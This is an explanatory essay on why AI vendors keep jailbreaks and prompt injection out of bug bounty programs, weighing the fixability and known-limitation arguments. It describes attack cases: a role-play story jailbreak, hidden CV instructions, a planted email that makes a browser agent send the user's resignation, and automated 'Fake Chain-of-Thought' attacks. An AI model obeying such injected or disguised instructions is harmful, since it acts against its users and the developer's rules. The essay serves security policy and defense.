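# Why AI vendors exclude model behavior from bug bounties: the fixability and known-limitation arguments

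## What a bug bounty pays for and what counts as model behavior

A bug bounty is a program that pays outside researchers for reports of flaws that meet the vendor's published rules. Software companies use bounties to learn about security holes before attackers exploit them, and many companies that sell AI systems now run them too. These companies commonly pay for reports of holes in their websites, apps or servers. Most will not pay a researcher for using prompts to make the AI model misbehave, and security researchers and vendors disagree about whether they should. The disagreement centers on how a bounty program handles a report and where a model's behavior comes from.

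### From report to payment

Many organizations accept reports without paying for them, so a vendor can welcome a type of report and still offer no bounty for it. *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, issued in 2020 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, requires federal agencies to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy but leaves bounties optional. Such a policy states which systems researchers may test and where to send their findings, and commits the agency not to take legal action over good-faith work. CISA notes that money attracts people who might not otherwise look but can also attract more low-quality reports. HackerOne, which hosts both paid and unpaid programs, likens the unpaid kind to the slogan "see something, say something" in its guide *VDP vs BBP*.

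Both paid and unpaid programs have a scope, which is the list of products and kinds of flaw for which they will accept or pay for reports. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, publishes in *Life of a Security Issue* its whole procedure for handling a report that is in scope.

The researcher files a report that only a few people can see, ideally with steps to reproduce the bug and a working demonstration. A member of the security team, with some automated help, then triages the report by confirming that the bug occurs, judging its severity, searching for earlier reports of it, identifying the affected versions and assigning it to a developer. The developer writes a fix, usually with a test that will fail if the bug returns, and marks the bug "Fixed". The report then goes to a panel, which sets the reward based on the bug's severity and impact, the quality of the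 report and whether the researcher proposed a patch. Google's finance staff then pay the researcher. The report normally becomes public fourteen weeks after the bug is marked "Fixed".

Other programs pay earlier. *Earning Cash Rewards*, a page from Bugcrowd, another hosting company, says the reward comes when the vendor accepts the report as valid and its status changes to "Unresolved". HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide* estimates that triage takes roughly two to four business days and that payment comes about two weeks after submission. It lists the repair after payment, but it also says that payment typically follows the repair. The industry has therefore not settled whether a bounty pays for a fix or for the information.

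The size of a bounty depends largely on the severity of the flaw. Bugcrowd's severity scale runs from P1, critical, to P5, a weakness nobody can exploit. OpenAI used that scale as a starting point in the rules it had posted by 2024. It offered $200 to $6,500 for most flaws, up to $20,000 for the best finds, and nothing for P5.

### Duplicates and the public catalog

Only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. A later report is a duplicate, meaning a report of a flaw the vendor already knows about, and by custom it earns nothing. Google's *Duplicates* mentions a researcher who lost out by seconds. Bugcrowd also withholds cash if the vendor already had the problem on its own list of known issues, even if no other researcher had reported it.

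Deciding whether two reports describe the same flaw takes some judgment, and the usual test is based on the repair. Anderson, in *Duplicate, related or known vulnerability reports*, advises clients of the bounty platform Intigriti to ask whether the fix for the first report would have fixed the other. Bugcrowd's *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates* puts the rule as "Touch the code (or make a change), pay the bug." If a researcher finds ten places where a website runs a visitor's input as a database command, a flaw known as SQL injection, each place usually needs its own repair, so the researcher earns ten rewards. If fifty pages lack the same protection against forged requests, and switching it on once would cover them all, the researcher earns one. Bugcrowd adds that a filter placed in front of the site to block malicious input does not count as the repair, since the faulty code remains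 and someone will find a way around the filter.

A serious flaw may also receive a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalog of identified software vulnerabilities. The number lets vendors, customers and defenders confirm that they are discussing the same flaw, but it comes with no payment. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Here too, flaws that developers could fix independently of one another should get separate numbers. The rules tell the organizations that assign numbers, many of them vendors, to do so "whether or not a Fix is available", and forbid them to base the decision solely on the product being AI.

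### Why a model has no line to correct

In ordinary software, a programmer has written down what should happen. If a website shows a private document to the wrong person, a check is missing or wrong somewhere in its code, and a developer can find where.

A language model generates text by calculating how likely each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The calculation uses billions of numbers called weights. Developers don't set these by hand. Training adjusts them slightly, over and over, until the model's output comes closer to what its developers want. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) contrasts the explicit instructions of traditional software with these "probabilistic rules learned from vast quantities of data". Model behavior is what a trained model says or does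 in response to input, as distinct from the ordinary code around it. If a chatbot declines to explain how to steal a car, the refusal comes from the combined effect of many weights, not from a rule that an engineer could find and read in a file.

A database can keep a command separate from the data it handles, but a model receives both as one run of tokens. This difference is central to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that developers may never be able to block malicious instructions in a model's input as completely as they can block SQL injection.

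A vendor can try to correct unwanted model behavior in four places. It can train the model further, for instance on examples of the refusals it wants, which changes the weights and may also change other behavior. It can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that an application's developer places ahead of the user's text ("You are a helpful financial assistant"). That takes minutes, but the model receives the new instruction as more text and may not follow it. The vendor can also filter the input for forbidden requests and the output for forbidden answers. David C is wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording a request.

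The last place is the ordinary software that controls which files the model may open, which commands it may run, and when a person must approve an action. These limits hold whatever text the model produces, and David C wants designers to rely on them most. He endorses the rule that a model handling material from an outside party should have only that party's privileges. A model that reads email from strangers would then have no access to tools a stranger should not use.

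In security, a patch is a specific change to code or configuration that removes a specific flaw, while a mitigation makes an attack rarer or less harmful without removing its cause. Retraining, a new system prompt and a better filter are usually mitigations. A limit in the surrounding software can be a patch, but it only removes the way the attack causes harm, and the model stays as easy to fool as before.

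### The ways a model goes wrong

The vocabulary is newer than the rest of the field, and its terms overlap. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to break its developer's rules. Some jailbreaks work for only one request, while a universal jailbreak is a single method that works across many forbidden requests. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "direct prompt injection" to mean that the user's text overrides instructions that should take priority over it, such as the system prompt. Many jailbreaks also fit that description.

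In indirect prompt injection, the victim is the model's user. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or message, and the model follows them against the user's interest. David C gives the example of a job applicant who puts invisible text in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter didn't write that instruction and may never notice it.

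A hallucination needs no attacker at all. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models".

How much this matters depends on what the model is connected to. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to act, for example by reading files, browsing or running commands. It feeds the result of each action back into the model as input, and NIST points out that an attacker who controls some of that input could hijack the agent and make it act for them.

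### Two invented reports

Suppose a company's chatbot saves customers' conversations and has a rule against explaining how to steal cars. The company receives two reports.

In the permission report, a researcher has logged in to her own account, changed the last digit of the web address, and found herself reading a stranger's saved conversation. The server never checked whether the conversation was hers. In the jailbreak report, a researcher has asked the chatbot for a short story in which a retired thief teaches his nephew the trade, step by step. The chatbot wrote the story, and the steps were real. (Role-play of this sort is one of the standard techniques in NIST's catalog.)

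Many companies would reject the jailbreak report at the scope check. *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* (Pringle, 2023) reported that OpenAI excluded complaints about model content when it opened its bounty. In criteria from the same year, Google excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations in a user's own session and directed reports of them to a separate channel. But suppose the imaginary company has no such exclusion, and a triager has to take both reports through every step.

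The permission report is quick to reproduce. The triager sets up two test accounts, changes the digit and sees the wrong conversation every time. The story prompt works on six tries out of ten, because chatbots generally choose among likely tokens with an element of chance. Its attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the model do what the attacker wants, is 60%. This inconsistency makes the report harder to verify, but a program can set a threshold. OpenAI (2026) did this in a newer bounty for safety problems, which accepts hijacked agents if the behavior occurs at least half the time.

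The check for duplicates causes more trouble. If someone else had reached the same stranger's conversation through the company's phone app, the triager would ask whether one correction on the server closes both routes, and a developer could answer. But suppose that last month somebody got the same car-theft instructions by asking for a locksmith's exam paper, and the company responded with some retraining that made the exam prompt work less often. That retraining wasn't a fix, so the triager can't decide whether the story prompt is a duplicate by asking if the same fix covers both. The company could treat every new wording as a new flaw and pay without limit, or it could treat all wordings as one weakness that it has known about since before the program opened, and never pay anyone.

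The permission report rates high on severity because any customer can read any other customer's private conversations. The jailbreak researcher saw only text he had asked for, in his own session, so the triager has to estimate what a reader could do with it and whether a search engine would have supplied it anyway. Text about car theft may add little to what a reader could already do, but help with a biological weapon would be more serious. OpenAI leaves jailbreaks out of its public safety bounty but periodically runs private bounties for that kind of content.

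Then both reports go to the engineers. One engineer adds a check that the person requesting a conversation owns it, writes a test, and closes the permission report that afternoon. For the jailbreak report, the engineers train the model to refuse the story prompt, but a version set on a pirate ship still gets through. They add a line about fiction to the system prompt, which helps somewhat. They install an output filter, which catches most of the instructions but also blocks a mechanic's legitimate question. They can't prevent the harm by restricting the surrounding software, because the text itself is harmful.

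The jailbreak report does not get past this step. The company may have usefully cut the success rate from 60% to 5%, but nobody can truthfully mark the bug "Fixed", so under a procedure like Chromium's it never reaches the reward panel. The permission researcher is paid, while the jailbreak researcher probably gets a polite note and a status such as "Informative", which HackerOne's *Report States* describes as common for known issues and accepted risks. A CVE is also unlikely, because the CVE Program advises against counting a bypass of an "inherently imperfect" defense as a vulnerability unless the defense is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw of its own.

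The same model weakness can lead to a different outcome if the manipulative text is in a web page, and a customer's agent reads it and emails the customer's files to a stranger. The attack now has a victim, and the engineers could require the customer's approval before any file is sent. Google's 2023 criteria accepted prompt injections that are invisible to the victim and alter the victim's account.

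Vendors and their critics disagree about what a bounty should do with reports that stall in this way. Vendors argue that bounties are for separate defects that somebody can fix, and that a weakness they have already admitted is not a discovery. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes a related argument about the public vulnerability catalog: the model is doing what it was built to do, so any flaw belongs to the application that exposed it. Critics answer that these arguments let a company avoid paying for the problems it cannot solve. Others would judge a report by the result rather than the mechanism, a view that Piao and colleagues describe in their survey of 264 vendors' policies. On this view, if a command leaks private data, it hardly matters whether the command went to a database or to a model. OpenAI's 2026 program falls between these positions because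 it pays for reports of hijacked agents but not for ordinary jailbreaks.

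## Why vendors say bounties are for patchable defects

The invented jailbreak report stalled when no engineer could truthfully mark it "Fixed". Vendors say that nearly all such reports will stall there too, and that a bounty program is the wrong place to send them because its rules assume a repair. They usually combine four claims into this one argument: that no patch exists, that nobody can write a fair rule for duplicates, that the results don't reproduce reliably, and that a research team can use the reports but a security team mostly can't. Any of these could be true without the others; for instance, a jailbreak might work every time and still have no patch.

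### OpenAI's test of a direct fix

OpenAI has excluded model behavior from its bug bounty since the program opened in April 2023, when TechTarget, a technology news site, quoted a rule that put "issues related to the content of model prompts and responses" out of scope. In rules posted by July 2024, OpenAI justified the exclusion by saying that model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and that addressing them often takes substantial research. Lines in capitals above and below the passage told readers to stop and not skim over it, so OpenAI had presumably been getting many of these reports anyway.

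Some of the excluded examples look like break-ins. A user asks the model to pretend to be a computer and run a command, and the model generates convincing output without running anything. ChatGPT can also run real Python code inside a sandbox, an environment isolated from the company's other systems, and OpenAI described that as an intended feature. Researchers who believed they had escaped the sandbox had to include the output of a command that identifies the machine. OpenAI wanted evidence about a system that its engineers could check. For the same reason, it made an exception to the content rule for model output with a "directly verifiable security impact" on a service in scope.

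OpenAI also tied credit to repair. It promised to acknowledge the first person to report a unique vulnerability that "leads to a code or configuration change", and to fix validated vulnerabilities in a timely manner. The second promise makes the exclusion easier to understand, because accepting a jailbreak as a validated vulnerability would commit OpenAI to a timely repair that it did not know how to make.

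OpenAI still applied the test in March 2026, when it opened a separate bounty for safety problems and continued to exclude jailbreaks. It said it might pay for flaws outside the listed categories, case by case, if researchers identified a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations from its policy on assigning CVEs and directs people who find them to other channels.

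OpenAI now pays extra for reports of ordinary security flaws when they make the repair easier. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November the company more than quadrupled its typical rewards for medium, high and critical security findings and added a multiplier for high-quality reports. OpenAI explained that a reliable proof of concept (a working demonstration of the attack) helps engineers develop a fix because it isolates the bug, shows when an attacker can exploit it and demonstrates the impact. A transcript of a successful jailbreak can demonstrate impact, but it doesn't isolate anything an engineer could replace.

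### One piece of abuse or a change to the product

Google drew a similar line before chatbots were common. It had a bounty for "abuse risks", which are ways to misuse a product that may be working as designed. Google (2020) paid only for reports that "will result in changes to the product code", not for those that lead to the removal of individual pieces of abusive content. For example, if a researcher reports a fraudulent listing on a map, Google can remove it, but another fraudster can post a new one. If the researcher shows how to post thousands of listings without triggering a limit, engineers can change the limit and make later fraud harder.

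A jailbreak fits this distinction awkwardly. The researcher has found a method, which sounds like the second kind of report. But if the company can only respond by training the model to refuse that one prompt, the result is much closer to taking down a single listing.

Google applied this thinking to AI in its bounty for generative AI products, which received more than 140 reports and paid out over $50,000 in its first year. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) gives three reasons for excluding jailbreaks: they typically affect only the user's own session, they are hard to de-duplicate, and there may be infinitely many of them for any given model, so fully mitigating them "may be completely infeasible".

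The point about the user's own session is more about harm than about whether the vendor can fix the problem. It doesn't apply to indirect prompt injection, where the victim is someone else, and it is weak when the text could help the user hurt other people.

The fixability argument depends more on the claim that the number of jailbreaks is unlimited. Suppose a website has forty permission flaws. If each reward leads to one fix, forty rewards remove them all, and well before then an attacker has to search much harder to find one. If a chatbot has unlimited jailbreaks and each reward only leads it to refuse one more prompt, attackers can find a jailbreak about as easily after forty rewards as after one. The vendor may have learned something from the forty reports, but it hasn't got the reduction in vulnerabilities that a bounty normally buys. The argument also depends on jailbreaks being interchangeable,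 so it applies better to a new wording of an old trick than to a universal jailbreak, which is presumably much harder to find.

The lack of a fix also complicates publication. Brown and Jaycox wrote that Google buys "bugs, not silence", but to qualify for a reward, a researcher must give the company time to fix an issue before publishing. That wait ends when engineers fix a permission flaw, but it has no clear end for a jailbreak they can only make less likely to work. The researcher must then either wait indefinitely or publish an attack that still works some of the time.

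### No obvious rule for duplicates

Google's programs pay whoever reports a flaw first, and Brown and Jaycox said they had struggled to write rules that apply this to jailbreaks. Two reports usually count as the same flaw if one fix would close both, but that test doesn't work if there is no fix. A program could compare jailbreaks in some other way, but the obvious methods all reward or punish the wrong people.

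A company that paid bounties for jailbreaks would have to decide which reports were duplicates. If it compared the wording of prompts, it would pay for every paraphrase of one working prompt. If it compared techniques, all role-play would count as one flaw. The first person to use a short story would be paid, and a later researcher with a very different story would get nothing, even if that story still worked after the company had retrained the model against the first one. If it compared the forbidden results, then once anybody had obtained instructions for stealing a car, a researcher who got the same instructions by a new method would have filed a duplicate.

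Ordinary bug bounty programs also make debatable decisions about duplicates, and a vendor could pick one rule for identifying duplicate jailbreaks and accept the complaints. Google did not treat the problem as permanent. Brown and Jaycox announced plans to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to work out how to classify their impact and identify duplicates. They acknowledged that jailbreaks do real damage and that academics and bug hunters kept asking Google to include jailbreaks in its bounty program.

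### Reproducing a behavior that comes and goes

A triager has to reproduce a bug before passing it to engineers. Brown and Jaycox reported that even a well-written report with a clear video of the bad behavior was sometimes not enough to reproduce it. Closely related models can respond differently to the same question. The model may have been trained further since the researcher's test, or may have a different system prompt, and a problem can disappear and return as the training changes. Attacks spread over a long conversation are even harder to reproduce.

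A model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a different answer even with the same model and settings. When a prompt fails to reproduce the reported behavior, staff can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the behavior occurs, say, "about once every hundred times" and they should keep trying.

If a triager keeps trying to reproduce a behavior that occurs with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of missing it *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, that figure must be at most 5%, so the triager needs at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*) tries. The last column of this table assumes, for illustration, that somebody spends half a minute reading each answer.

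| How often the behavior occurs | Tries for a 95% chance of seeing it | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 2½ hours |
| 1 in 20 | 59 | about 30 minutes |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | about 15 minutes |
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 2½ minutes |

A triager who stopped after 100 tries would miss a one-in-100 behavior 37% of the time. After 299 failed tries, the triager could conclude only that the behavior probably occurs less than once in 100 tries under the triager's conditions, not that the researcher was wrong, since the researcher's conditions may have been different. If the company has since updated the model, testing the new version can't establish what the old one did.

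A minimum success rate, such as the 50% that OpenAI requires for reports of hijacked agents, spares triagers from investigating rare behavior. But it also requires them to measure how often an attack works, and one success in five tries does not establish that it works half the time. Suppose a triager makes ten tries and accepts the report if at least five succeed. An attack that works 40% of the time would pass about 37% of the time, and one that works 60% of the time would fail about 17% of the time. More tries would reduce these errors but take more work.

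Conventional software has intermittent bugs too. In a race condition, for example, the outcome depends on which of two operations finishes first, so a tester may run the program many times without seeing the failure. But an engineer who suspects a race condition can confirm it by reading the code, while staff investigating a model mostly have to keep sampling its outputs.

Of the difficulties vendors cite, this is the one they could most easily solve with money. A script can send the same prompt 299 times and another model can sort the answers, so a one-message jailbreak might take a person a few minutes to check instead of 2½ hours. Automation helps less with a long conversation in which every reply changes what the attacker types next. Attackers can also run scripts, so a low success rate does not make a behavior harmless.

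### Sending the report to the people who train the model

Google put more emphasis on who should receive these reports when it opened a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), both Google vice presidents responsible for security, asked people to report content-based safety concerns through each product's feedback function. They explained that this function records details, such as the user's context and the model version, that Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behavior and carry out "long-term, model-wide safety training". Ten months earlier, Brown and Jaycox had said that Google would look for safe ways to collect the details needed to reproduce AI bugs, and the feedback function collects some of them automatically.

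In a statement quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google said a reward program was not "the right format for addressing content-related issues", because the program exists to get security and abuse problems reported directly to Google and to reward researchers promptly. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* gives hallucinations and copyright problems as examples of such issues. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* already directed complaints about copyrighted output to a separate reporting channel.

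The delay between a report and a fix is a serious problem for paying bounties on model behavior. A security engineer can act on one good report of a permission hole the same afternoon. One transcript of a chatbot explaining car theft is much less useful to the people who train the model, because they need to find trends across many reports. From a thousand transcripts, they might learn that fictional framing works more often in one language than in another, or that an update has brought back an old failure. They might then change the training data and release a better model months later. By then nobody could tell which researchers' reports had led to the improvement, so a vendor that pays for fixes would not know whom to pay.

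OpenAI made much the same case in its 2024 rules, where it told people to use a separate form so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model. But it also said it might reward academic research on model safety in "very limited cases". Google planned to fund work on jailbreaks through grants instead of paying for each jailbreak. A vendor can send a report to its research team and still pay the person who wrote it. So the argument that reports should go to researchers supports a separate channel, but it supports an unpaid one only if a typical report is worth very little by itself.

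### What triage costs

Staff have to read every report, including the ones that earn nothing. Suppose a program receives 600 reports a year and spends $150 of staff time on each, for a total of $90,000. If one report in six is useful, roughly the share that led to mitigations in the first year of Google's AI bounty, the program gets 100 useful reports at $900 each. If one in 100 is useful, it gets six at $15,000 each. Neither figure includes the bounties paid to researchers.

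A vendor has reason to fear the second outcome if it starts paying for jailbreaks. Finding a permission hole takes some technical skill, but anyone who can type can attempt a jailbreak and use a chatbot to produce variations. A clear exclusion lets a triager close a jailbreak report in a minute or two. However, the vendor can't know how many reports it would get until it tries. The $150 figure is also a guess, and better automation could reduce it.

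### The floods of 2026

In 2026 several large bounty programs restricted who could submit reports, what proof they had to provide and how much they could earn, because AI tools had made it easy to produce a plausible report.

Google first tightened the rules of its bounty for the open-source software it publishes. By April it was demanding stronger evidence for some reports, as quoted in Briefly's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*. A researcher might need to reproduce the flaw in OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service for open-source projects, or show a patch that the project had already accepted. Google complained that some AI-written reports contained hallucinations about how an attacker could trigger the flaw. The stricter rules evidently did not help enough, and from October 1 the program stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities, as Markovic (2026) reported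 in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", and promised an update in early 2027.

In May, GitHub described a sharp increase in weak reports and noted that some other programs had shut down entirely. It began requiring a working proof of concept. It also replaced cash with branded merchandise for reports that lead to a code or documentation fix but don't demonstrate significant security impact, so a fix alone no longer guarantees payment. In July, GitHub (2026) created an invitation-only tier for researchers with a record of good findings and limited newcomers to its public program to four submissions until they establish a track record. The Hacker News calculated in *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) that public rewards fell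 by at least half at every level of severity. A critical finding in the public program now earns $10,000, down from $20,000 to $30,000 or more.

Apple limited how many reports a researcher can have open at once. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*, the cap took effect in June with a 30-day cooling-off period, and researchers can ask for a higher quota. Under its *Terms and Conditions*, Apple can also remove people who repeatedly submit false claims, such as AI-generated reports that no human has checked.

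The cap soon affected a serious finding. Bynario, a seven-person security company, had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 bugs in macOS, the Mac's operating system, in three weeks. MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) reports that one of them could have let an attacker take complete control of a Mac, but Bynario had already hit its limit after five reports that year. Apple contacted the company after the *Financial Times* took up the story. So Apple faced both worthless reports and real flaws, which AI tools were finding faster than its staff could review them.

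These floods of reports mostly concerned ordinary software. Google's frozen program covered projects such as the Go programming language and the Angular web framework, and Bynario's bugs were in an operating system. GitHub mentioned prompt injection among the reports it turns away, but its complaints about missing demonstrations and theoretical attacks applied to every kind of flaw. The events of 2026 therefore support the general claim that triage takes a lot of work, and they show how quickly reports that are easy to produce can overwhelm a program, but they are poor evidence that reports about model behavior are worse than other reports.

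The companies also kept paying for ordinary flaws. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) noted that Google expected its total payouts to keep rising from a record $17.1 million in 2025, even as the Internet Bug Bounty, an outside program, paused submissions. When Google froze part of its open-source bounty, it suggested that researchers try its other programs, including one that pays for security improvements to its open-source code. A researcher who finds a flaw in Go can submit a fix along with the evidence, but someone who jailbreaks Gemini, Google's chatbot, cannot, because only Google can retrain the model.

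## Why vendors say a known limitation is not a finding

Vendors' second objection to paying for jailbreaks is that a bounty pays for new information, and a report of a weakness the vendor has already admitted provides none. This objection would apply even if engineers could fix jailbreaks.

The known-limitation argument is separate from the fixability argument, so a critic could accept one and reject the other. A duplicate report of a missing permission check earns no bounty, however easy the flaw is to fix. A jailbreak based on a previously unknown trick would be new information for the vendor, even if its engineers had no idea how to fix it.

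### The ordinary rule on known issues

In its October 2023 criteria for AI bug reports, Google wrote that "issues that we already know about are not eligible for reward". It said this was consistent with the rest of its program, and the rule is much older than chatbots.

The rule against paying for known flaws makes sense for ordinary flaws. A vendor that is already tracking a flaw learns little from a duplicate report. Paying for duplicates would also invite abuse, because a researcher could share a finding with friends who would each report it. If the vendor published a list of open problems, anyone could claim money for the items on it. Google recommends its research grants to researchers who report a known flaw in good faith, since the grants pay even when the researcher finds no vulnerability.

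Only the vendor can see its own tracker, so researchers can't easily check a claim that it already knew about a problem. HackerOne's *Bug Bounty Maturity Framework* advises programs to reject a report as an internal duplicate only when they can show that they knew first. A program might cite the tracking number and date of an earlier internal test, and the evidence should concern the same root cause. Bugcrowd's *Viewing Known Issues* explains that researchers can see, before they start, how many known issues a program has for each product and category of flaw.

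Google's sentence doesn't define what counts as knowing about an issue. This matters for prompt injection because almost everyone in the field now describes it as a known problem.

### What vendors and officials concede

OpenAI acknowledged in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that it expected to work on the problem for years. The product it discussed is an agent that reads web pages, clicks and types inside the user's browser. In OpenAI's demonstration, an attacker plants an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sends the user's resignation to the chief executive. In a separate explainer, OpenAI called resistance to such attacks a "hard, open problem".

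By March 2026 OpenAI was designing its products on the assumption that some attacks would succeed. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so it trains the worker and also caps refunds.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar view. In December 2025, David C described prompt injection there as a kind of "confused deputy" problem, in which someone without privileges tricks a privileged program into acting for them. Developers can usually fix such problems, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He tells security teams to manage prompt injection as a residual risk and to beware of any product that promises to stop it. He adds that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

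Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security made much the same point at a security conference in June, saying that practitioners had long known about prompt injection but had still not solved the underlying problem (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Fogel contributes to OWASP, an organization that publishes guidance on software security.

These public warnings help the vendors' case, because a researcher who shows only that an agent will sometimes obey hidden text has confirmed a risk that was already disclosed. But the warnings cover a whole class of attacks, and nobody could tell from them which email will fool which agent.

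### Microsoft's list of what Windows does not defend

The closest older precedent is Microsoft's criteria for fixing vulnerabilities in Windows, which it said it was publishing to be more transparent and to set researchers' expectations (Microsoft, 2018). Microsoft asks whether a reported vulnerability violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough. If both answers are yes, Microsoft intends to release a security update or guidance. Otherwise, by default, it will only consider the problem for a later version of Windows.

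A security boundary separates code and data with different levels of trust. For example, one user of a computer shouldn't be able to read another's files without permission, so a flaw that allows this crosses a boundary. An administrator who tampers with the kernel, the core of the operating system, does not cross one, because administrators can already disable security features and uninstall updates.

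Microsoft also lists "defense-in-depth" features, which make attacks harder but may not stop them completely because of design limits. By default, it doesn't issue security updates for bypasses, but its bounty programs cover many of these features. Microsoft can therefore pay for a report without promising a prompt fix.

Microsoft promises neither a fix nor a bounty for bypasses of User Account Control (UAC), the Windows feature that asks for consent before a program makes system-wide changes. Microsoft has since built a replacement, Administrator Protection. Google's Project Zero (2026), a team that looks for software flaws, described it as an attempt to create a secure boundary where UAC had none.

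UAC's main weakness was that a user's limited and administrator modes shared one account. Microsoft soon stopped treating UAC as a security boundary, so fixing bypasses became a low priority. According to Google Project Zero, a public tool now lists 81 techniques for bypassing UAC, and malware regularly uses known ones, although Microsoft has fixed some in major updates.

The Project Zero researcher had noticed another possible bypass years earlier. It would redirect an administrator program's C: drive to files that an ordinary user controlled. The researcher never found a practical way to use it against UAC and decided that, since UAC was not a boundary, "there was no point reporting it". Administrator Protection inadvertently made the old idea work by using a separate, hidden administrator account and starting a new session each time. Microsoft had invited the researcher to examine the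 feature before release, and it fixed this bypass and the eight others the researcher reported.

In June 2026, another bypass of Administrator Protection received a CVE identifier. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists its severity as 7.8 out of 10 in *CVE-2026-42829* (2026). Under UAC, Microsoft had tolerated ways for an ordinary program to gain administrator power silently, but it treated the same result as a vulnerability once it had promised that Administrator Protection would prevent it.

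The case also shows how an exclusion can discourage useful reports. The loss was probably small here, because a report made years earlier would have described an attack that didn't yet work.

AI vendors can fairly cite Windows as evidence that a responsible company may publish limitations and decline to treat each example as an urgent defect. Microsoft appealed to security boundaries again in January 2026, in a dispute over its Copilot assistant. But the Windows criteria list particular components and what each one can't protect, whereas "prompt injection" is a technique that can affect any tool or file an agent can reach.

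### Three meanings of "known"

A vendor that calls a reported problem known could mean any of three things. The problem may be a tracked flaw, meaning this exact flaw is already in the vendor's tracker. It may belong to an acknowledged class, meaning the vendor has admitted that flaws of this type exist. Or it may be an accepted behavior, which the vendor intended or has decided to tolerate.

The argument is strong for a tracked flaw, because the vendor already has the information and can prove it with a dated record. Even so, HackerOne suggests that programs limit how long an unfixed flaw can block later reports, with thresholds of 90 days for critical flaws, 180 days for high-severity ones and a year for everything else. After that, the program might pay a full or partial bounty, because an unfixed flaw still puts users at risk.

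The known-limitation argument is much weaker when applied to an acknowledged class of vulnerability. Security teams have known about SQL injection for nearly 30 years, yet a bounty program would look absurd if it rejected a new instance for that reason. A vendor could reply that each SQL injection needs its own repair, while all prompt injections share one cause in the model.

The vendor is right about the common cause but has no fix for it. If a vendor files every prompt injection under an entry it never expects to close, every future report becomes a duplicate, whatever the researcher found. The hosting companies' advice on widespread flaws generally assumes that the vendor will eventually fix them. Anderson says a client may put a class of widespread flaws out of scope while its engineers fix the problem, and then bring it back. For prompt injection, that exclusion would have no obvious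 end.

HackerOne's *Detailed Platform Standards* has a rule that AI vendors could adapt. When many reports show the same widespread problem, a program typically pays the first three in full and may add a single bonus for the rest. A later report can still earn a full bounty if it changes how the vendor understands the fix or shows that the problem extends to a clearly separate system. Under such a rule, most rewordings of an old prompt injection would earn little or nothing, but an unusual one might earn the full bounty.

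OpenAI had known about prompt injection for years, but it still learned enough from new examples to change its models. In December 2025, it updated its browser agent after discovering a new class of prompt injections. A model that OpenAI had trained to attack the agent found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a later automated attacker. An early version discovered "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks, which succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. OpenAI used attacks from this line of tools in training, and the success rate fell below 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

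The vendor's best answer is that its own tools found these attacks. When OpenAI set GPT-Red and human testers against GPT-5.1 in the same scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them and the humans in 13%. If vendors can generate attacks this well, a growing share of outside reports may repeat attacks the vendors already have. That would justify rejecting a report only if it matches an attack in the vendor's records and so describes a flaw the vendor is already tracking. Outsiders also still find useful examples. To show how prompt injection had come to resemble social engineering, OpenAI used an attack that outside researchers had reported in 2025 and that worked half the time in testing.

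A vendor that accepts a known behavior is judging its risk, because knowing that a product behaves a certain way doesn't establish that the behavior is safe. HackerOne lets a program accept the risk of some flaws regardless of their calculated severity. Some of these judgments are easy, such as Google's decision not to pay for a harmful answer that anyone could already find online.

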